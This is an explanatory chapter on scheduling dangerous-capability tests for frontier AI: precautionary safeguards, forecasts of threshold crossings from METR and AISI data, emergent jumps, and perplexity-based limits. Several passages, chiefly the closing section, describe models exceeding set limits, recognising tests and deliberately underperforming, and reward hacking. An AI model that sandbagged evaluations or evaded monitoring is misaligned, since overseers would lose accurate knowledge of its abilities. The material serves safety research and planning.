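The problem this time was the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous ability. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect such limits. A good result on this for one version is evidently a poor guide to the next, even when they are only weeks apart, so each version needs its own test. The tests on GPT-6.1 Astra came after OpenAI had planned a public release, but in time to prevent it.

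### Treating the threshold as reached

Sometimes a decision is due before tests can show whether a model has reached the threshold. The developer can then act as if it has and apply the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It released the model with stronger protection against theft and filters aimed at weapons-related requests, and kept the option of removing these protections if later tests put the model below the threshold.

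OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe biological harm.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, the precaution has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives:

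p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should take the precaution whenever p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. More testing is useful only if it could move the developer's estimate of p across the threshold before the decision.

For Opus 4, F was fairly small because the filters covered a narrow set of topics that few customers need. Cybersecurity is harder, since attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and some with no obvious link to security. When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour intervenes in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. Many defenders also had to wait for access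 to the model's advanced cyber abilities. If Astra had been below the threshold, these users and defenders would have lost time unnecessarily.

False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. Gekker and colleagues point out that people may lose trust in an evaluation that is too strict and pay less attention when a real danger appears. A developer can limit this damage by saying openly that it is acting on uncertainty, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, and by continuing to test after release. If it stops testing once the safeguards are on, it won't learn whether they were needed, or how close the model is to the next threshold.

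The precaution is much more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, where a false alarm can hold up training for weeks. This is a reason to give testers more time at higher thresholds, and to start early so that the extra time doesn't delay the safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI could take the precaution in 2025 because they had suitable safeguards ready. A developer without any would have to hold the model back while it built them. In the earlier example, where testing takes one month and safeguards take three, a developer that waits for a bad result before starting on the safeguards holds the model back for four months. A developer that starts both on the same day has the safeguards after three months, and if the result is good, it has wasted one month of work on safeguards.

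## Forecasting when a threshold will be reached

The earlier example assumed that the model would reach the capability threshold on 1 December 2028. In practice, a developer has to forecast that date before counting back from it. In most recent cases with a clear record, models reached the forecast level earlier than predicted, which shortens the lead time.

### Four ways to make a forecast

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What the forecaster does | Result |
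|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Scores of small models trained for the purpose | Fits a curve to score against compute and extends it | The training compute at which a model should cross |
| Observational scaling laws | Published scores of many companies' models | Combines benchmarks into one index, relates it to the dangerous ability and extends the trend | An index value, and a date if the trend holds |
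| Time-horizon extrapolation | Time horizons and release dates of past leading models | Fits a doubling time | A release date |
| Expert surveys and prediction markets | A precisely worded question | Collects probabilities or prices | A range of dates with probabilities |

Scaling laws suit a developer planning a particular training run. The developer trains several small models in the same way, with increasing amounts of compute, and measures how their scores improve. Suppose models trained with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute score 10%, 16%, 22% and 28%. The score rises six points per doubling, so if experts put the threshold at 70%, a model should reach it after seven more doublings, at 1,024 units. A planned run of 500 units would end at about 64%, just below the threshold. The developer knows when the run will reach each amount of compute, so it can turn these figures into dates.

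Small errors in the slope matter a lot over such a distance. If larger models actually gain eight points per doubling, the same run ends at 76% and crosses the threshold. Small models may also fail the dangerous tasks completely, which leaves no slope to extend. And the curve leaves out whatever post-training adds.

METR's template policy for developers behind the frontier uses this method. Staff estimate how much compute a model would need to exceed each threshold, send the chief executive regular forecasts, and share their estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once the developer reaches the frontier, it must also argue in writing before scaling up its leading model that the next round of scaling won't cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

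A developer that can't afford a series of training runs can forecast from other companies' published models instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and plotted it over time. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can build working attacks. Published models have already been through post-training, so this method captures gains that a scaling law fitted to small runs would miss. But the models differ in many ways besides compute, and some may have been trained on the benchmark answers.

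Time-horizon extrapolation starts from METR's measurements. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The forecaster fits a doubling time to the h values of successive leading models and then calculates:

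crossing date = release date of the latest model + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ latest time horizon)

Experts can consider things that trend lines leave out, such as a new data centre or a promising technique. They need a question whose answer can be checked later, and asking when AI will be "dangerous at hacking" is too vague for that. Experts often start from the same trend lines and adjust them, so a survey that agrees with a trend doesn't independently confirm it.

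### Dating a 40-hour threshold

Suppose a developer sets a threshold for automated AI research at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The threshold is 7.5 times as long, or about 2.9 doublings away. METR's figures include three doubling times, depending on how far back the fitted data goes.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast crossing | Start of testing with four months' lead |
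|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | August 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | April 2026 |

The choice of fit moves the start date by ten months. The longest fit has the most data, but it includes models from 2019 that companies built very differently. The shortest fit is the most up to date, but it uses few models, and METR gave no uncertainty range for it. For the 131-day figure, METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing between October 2026 and March 2027.

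The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the window used. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an earlier post by AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), put it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the example, that change alone moves the crossing from March 2027 to December 2026.

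The starting figure is just as uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, models would cross the threshold in April 2027 if we start from the low end and in July 2026 if we start from the high end. If the starting figure is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time.

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, the threshold crossing would come about one month later with the 89-day doubling time and two months later with the 196-day one. These delays are small compared with the other errors.

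All these dates are release dates, because METR plots models by when they came out. If the threshold requires safeguards during development, the developer also has to subtract the weeks or months between having the model and releasing it.

### How solid the measurements are

In a January note, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). Two months later, METR (2026) tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

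Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut that figure by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. In another test, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's scores but lowered the original time horizon to 9 hours, because its failures on a few very easy tasks had made the fitted curve too flat. Better scores can therefore produce a later crossing date, in this case by almost two months if the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

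The slope of the trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. This doesn't help a developer choose between doubling times of 89 and 196 days, because that difference comes from which models are included in the fit.

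Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, so the trend fitted since 2023 includes this easier range and may make 40 hours look closer than it is.

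The next leading model, Opus 4.6, nevertheless had a longer time horizon than all three fits predicted. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the fits give time horizons of about 7, 8 and 9½ hours, while METR measured 12 hours. This is only weak evidence for faster growth because METR's range for Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours.

A developer also has to decide which success rate the threshold refers to. The 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% time horizon. If the developer required 80% success on 40-hour tasks rather than 50%, models would reach the threshold about fourteen months later, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. The right success rate depends on the harm. An attacker who can easily retry may be satisfied with a model that fails half the time, so a threshold for cyberattacks shouldn't require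 high reliability just because a later date is more comfortable.

### Forecasts that models overtook

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the clearest record for cyber abilities. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

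A hypothetical threshold of four hours at 80% success shows how the doubling time affects a schedule. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes, which is 3.9 doublings below the threshold. Models would reach the threshold in spring 2028 if the figure doubled every 8 months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. But by May 2026 AISI had found that Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model had passed four hours about a year before the February estimate of 4.7 months would have predicted.

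AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which looks stable. But this check covers only models already in the data, so it can't show whether a new model will break the trend. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction and doesn't show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

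Epoch AI's cyber index measures the same surprise in months, putting Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A developer who had relied on that trend and planned four months for testing and safeguards would have had only one to two months before GPT-5.5 arrived. Mythos Preview would have arrived about three months before testing was due to begin.

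In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, and usefully gave a range (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her median was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. By March, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, she expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

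Surveys have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, and models met or nearly met its forecasts for 2026 on coding problems and 80% time horizons ahead of schedule.

AI development may have sped up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that its AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, at least on well-specified tests (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). The test scores included those of three unreleased models, and the trend line became about twice as steep around October 2025.

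METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check its estimate of the acceleration. Few forecasters had expected the acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The blogger adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump at Mythos. A developer should therefore include its own unreleased models when it fits a trend.

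AI progress has sometimes been slower than expected. Before 2025, Greenblatt found the arguments for very rapid progress reasonably compelling, and says such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. The best model METR had measured by then, GPT-5, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR first measured one longer than eight hours in February 2026, with Opus 4.6. A developer that planned for August would have been ready about six months early, which would have cost money but left nobody unprotected.

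### Benchmark trends and real work

A forecast can predict benchmark results correctly and still get the threshold's date wrong, because the threshold describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's time horizon greatly overstate what research tasks AI can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% time horizon on this work was therefore two or three hours in October, while METR had measured 12 hours on its own suite in February. A developer that used METR's figure to forecast progress on OpenAI's kind of work would start two doublings too high.

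OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so on this measure their time horizon more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the time horizon at 80% success from June to October and finds much slower growth than METR's trend implies. The two comparisons use different months and success rates, and neither covers more than seven months.

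Progress also differs between kinds of work. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

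If a threshold requires both coding and research judgement, the date depends on whichever ability improves more slowly, and a forecast based on coding alone will be too early. There is less reason to expect such a delay for cyberattacks, because a working exploit is easy to check automatically and models have improved fastest on tasks of that kind.

### Stating and defending the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers should have to make assumptions like these public. The paper lists seven assumptions behind forecasts of future models. Several concern precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. The forecaster assumes that the precursors are necessary, that the tests measure them properly, and that the dangerous ability takes enough more compute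 than the precursors for somebody to notice in time. The forecaster also assumes that the developer is tracking everything that improves the model, including data and algorithms.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They propose that outside experts review the list, and that development halt if the justification is inadequate. Forecasters had no track record when the two wrote this. Results since then provide a short one, which mostly supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubts.

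In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe another failure that no safety buffer covers. The precursor and the dangerous ability may appear at the same time, for instance because one improvement in training produces both. Waiting for the precursor then gives no warning, however often developers test.

For the 40-hour example, a useful declaration would fit on a page. The developer would state which models it included in the fit and why, how wrong the starting figure could be, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and why METR's tasks resemble the research it worries about. An auditor could then ask why the developer chose the 196-day doubling time over the 89-day one. Without a declaration, the developer could quietly choose whichever fit gives the more convenient date.

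A developer might reply that its forecast only needs to be good enough to set a generous start date. This is a good argument. A developer that started in April 2026 would have been early enough under all three fits. If the slowest fit had been right, it would have started ten months sooner than necessary, but most of the extra work, such as building tests and training staff, would still have been useful.

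Recent forecasts show that a start date for testing would need a wide safety margin. Cotra's January forecast gave a 20% chance that time horizons would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026. A cautious developer with a four-month lead time would therefore have started testing at the end of August. By March, however, Cotra expected time horizons to reach 100 hours by the end of the year. If they grew at a steady exponential rate from 12 hours in early February to that level, they passed 40 hours in mid-August, two weeks before testing would have started. Nobody can confirm that date, because METR's older task suite isn't reliable above 16 hours.

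The AISI case is a stronger objection to the reply. A developer with a four-month lead time had to start around the beginning of 2026 to be ready for a crossing that spring. AISI didn't make its estimate until February, so any start date calculated from it would have been too late.

Scheduling tests to start well before the forecast date is a good approach while the threshold is several model generations away. Once the next model could plausibly reach the threshold, the developer should test every new model instead of using the forecast to decide whether to test. The forecast is still useful for planning work that takes longer than one model generation, such as building new evaluations or improving security.

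### Scheduling on the median or on an early percentile

The crossing is equally likely to come before or after the median date, so a developer that counts back from that date will start too late half the time, even if its forecast is perfectly calibrated. Counting back from the 10th percentile, the date before which the crossing has a 10% chance of happening, reduces this to one time in ten.

To calculate percentiles for the 40-hour example, suppose the developer gives the 131-day doubling time a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each. Suppose it also treats METR's range for Opus 4.5 as the middle 95% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median crossing date is then early December 2026, and the 10th percentile is late July. With a four-month lead time, testing has to start in early August if the developer plans around the median, or in late March if it plans around the 10th percentile.

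The difference of four and a half months replaces the allowance for forecast error in the earlier date formula, so the developer shouldn't subtract that allowance again. The weights are judgements, and this forecast assigns zero probability to a doubling time shorter than 89 days. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the real 10th percentile is earlier.

The right percentile depends on what each mistake costs. Let E be the cost of each month the developer starts too early, and L the cost of each month it starts too late. If both costs add up evenly, the cheapest date to plan for is the percentile

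q = E / (E + L)

If a month of starting late is nine times as bad as a month of starting early, q is 10%. The median is right only if the two are equally bad, which seems unlikely when starting late means running a dangerous model without protection.

The formula can give different answers for different parts of the work. A developer loses little by writing tests a few months early, so it might plan that work for the 5th percentile. It loses a lot if it restricts what customers can do while the danger is still far off, so it may reasonably wait for stronger evidence. Waiting also limits the damage if progress slows. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi expects rapid progress in 2027 but warns against plans that assume it and fail if the crucial events come later.

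A forecast also needs updating when a new model comes out. With a 131-day doubling time, the Opus 4.6 result moves the date when models are forecast to cross the 40-hour threshold from December 2026 to September, and the start of testing from August to May. A developer that recalculated as soon as METR published the result on 20 February would have had almost three months to prepare. If it instead reviewed its forecast every six months, it might have found in August that it should already have finished a month of tests and most of its safeguards.

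## Why capabilities jump between scheduled tests

A developer can update its forecast after every release and still miss a jump between two tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the model made more than eight months of normal progress in two months. At the tenfold annual growth assumed earlier, a developer that tested every two months would have allowed for 1.5-fold growth between tests, but eight months of progress is 4.6-fold growth. Adding one month for testing and three for safeguards, the developer would have needed a tenfold buffer instead of a 3.2-fold one.

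Capabilities can jump between scheduled tests because an ability appears abruptly as the underlying model improves, or because an upgrade adds ability without new pretraining. Sometimes the model already had the ability and the earlier test missed it.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, the arithmetic scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply. A developer that tested a model just below that level would have had no sign that the next one could do arithmetic.

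A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can create such a jump. Under the usual scoring, an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its scores improved smoothly with size. Using enough test questions to detect small differences, they also found that small models did slightly better than chance.

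The same thing can happen with a cyberattack. In this invented example, an attack has ten independent steps and fails if any step fails. The model's success rate on each step rises by five percentage points a quarter.

| Quarterly test | Success per step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 85% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 95% | 60% |

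Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% chance of completing the attack, which requires 93% success on each step. On the third test, the model's whole-attack score rose five points to 11%. The model will reach 93% per step in about eight months, but a straight-line projection of the whole-attack score would put the crossing almost two years away.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a better metric would have given an earlier warning. The jump still matters outside the test because an attack that completes nine of its ten steps may achieve nothing. Willison (2026), a software developer, described a similar jump in ordinary programming work. He felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed an "invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder problems.

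Later research suggests that some jumps aren't caused by the choice of metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tests. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scored with a smooth metric.

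Loss can therefore help predict a jump, but only if the developer knows the loss at which it will happen. Du and colleagues found those levels from models that had already passed them. Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to find them in advance in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also from 2024. They fine-tuned weaker models on the task, which made the ability appear earlier than with pretraining alone. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times the compute would have the ability. If compute grows tenfold a year, that gives up to about seven months' warning, enough for the four months of testing and safeguards in the earlier example. However, the tests were ordinary benchmarks, and a dangerous task that combines many skills may be harder to predict.

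If both sides of the debate are partly right, a developer should score each step of a dangerous task separately and base its alert threshold on those scores. When even the step scores stay at chance, the developer has no trend to extrapolate and has to test every substantially better model.

### Perplexity as a warning sign

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining and that a single number, perplexity, tracks this progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that the developer kept out of training.

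A text of three tokens is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 ≈ 1.39

The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

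OpenAI measures its models on text from its own codebase. The two middle columns below convert its figures, assuming that it uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
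| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further abilities, still unknown |

Regular testing found the jump in mathematics but didn't predict it. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, the model started solving them one after another. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and OpenAI may not have tests for it. He thinks research on pretraining itself could change in a similar way as soon as 2027.

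One upgrade is weak evidence that lower perplexity caused the results, because newer models usually also have better post-training. Anthropic's data give some support for a link. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than earlier models and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

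The perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently started to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the models' log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in almost three years at the old rate and in under five months at the new one. The faster rate comes from less than a year of data. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of only its most recent models.

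### Common limits on perplexity

Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A company would not go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He also wants shared rules for evaluating new models and attacking the safety arguments about them to be ready by the time anyone first uses the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

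Perplexity is useful for scheduling because a developer can measure it automatically on any checkpoint, before post-training and before anyone has built a test for the dangerous ability. If the limit were 0.70, and testing and building safeguards took four months, a developer on the new trend would have to start at about 0.75, whereas 0.71 would have been early enough on the old trend.

OpenAI lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress made outside pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Near that limit, perplexity would fall more slowly, but each drop would represent a larger gain in ability.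 A developer that tested after every drop of a fixed size would therefore allow larger jumps in ability between tests.

The comparison problem looks solvable. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with permission, and got 0.819. The two figures are comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way. A rule for the whole industry would need test data that every company could use and none had trained on.

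Toby Ord of Oxford University also objects to the use of program code in OpenAI's test. Recent models train on more code, so their scores could improve without a matching gain in general ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured 19 downloadable models on code, web text and a mixture of other data. The scores on the three types correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code rather than other text makes little difference, at least for those models.

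Post-training is the bigger problem. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

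| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. A developer that used loss as its only trigger would have had no reason to test either reasoning model.

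Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure once it becomes a limit. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn rewards in unwanted ways if the training tasks are flawed.

Kaplan would use several checks instead of a single limit on loss: capability benchmarks run after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

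Kaplan's criticisms are reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit, but it is still useful as one of several triggers. A developer should test early if loss drops sharply, but can't conclude from flat loss that nothing has changed.

### Upgrades and more computation per answer

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their perplexity stays the same, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date, to separate gains linked to better pretraining from those that came with time. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rise at the same perplexity was 52% as large.

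If that result applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress. Under a six-month testing rule, a model could still gain 3.5 points between tests, not much less than the 4.4-point gap between o1 and o3 in Epoch AI's table. Ivanov isn't sure the result does apply to those companies, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into post-training and extra computation.

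These gains can be uneven. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to IT之家, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The second upgrade raised the score more than twice as much as the first, so a buffer based on the first would have been too small for the second.

Capabilities have also grown faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the public index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures, at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The benchmarks mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Such jumps are therefore more likely in cyberattacks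 than in laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take weeks.

A rule based on raw pretraining compute can miss such an upgrade. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to models it had already pretrained. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If OpenAI had tested only when pretraining compute rose, it would not have tested GPT-5.

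Compute thresholds in law may have a similar gap. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. 机器之心 adds that many took far less. If his figure includes post-training, most of these models fall below California's threshold for a frontier model. Any that took more than 10^25 FLOP would still fall under the EU's presumption.

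In the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues measured such gains by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the post-training techniques they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single fivefold gain would exceed Anthropic's old fourfold limit. In the earlier buffer calculation, it would make e equal to 5 and raise the required buffer from 8.6 to 43.

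Extra computation can raise a model's ability without any change to the model. Consider a task where it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95^n

A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 51% in fourteen and 92% in fifty. If the capability threshold is 50% and the developer tests with ten attempts, the model falls below the threshold, but it is far above it for an attacker who can pay for fifty. Falling prices create the same gap, as does letting customers buy longer reasoning. A developer should therefore test with more computation than it currently sells, and test again before raising the limit on what customers can buy.

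### Models that recognise tests

All these schedules assume that a score reflects what the model can do, but that assumption is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which check how a model behaves, and 36 capability tests. They concluded in a November 2026 note for METR that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that the environment looks fake or that the task is bait.

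A model that recognises a test may still do its best on it. But it could also underperform, and testers would find it hard to distinguish this from a real lack of ability.

Underperformance on tests, whether deliberate or not, makes gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model's real success rate rises from 40% to 50% and then 60% over three quarterly tests, but its measured score stays at 40%. The developer sees no change and postpones the comprehensive assessment. When a customer or an outside tester later elicits the model's full ability, its score seems to have risen suddenly by 20 points. Running the same kind of test monthly would not have revealed the improvement, because the model would still have scored 40%.

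The problem may grow as models improve. In the 0.68 to 0.70 range, OpenAI expects models to be more aware of evaluations and training, and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower scores are better, but Kaplan cautions that greater awareness of tests makes the improvement harder to interpret.

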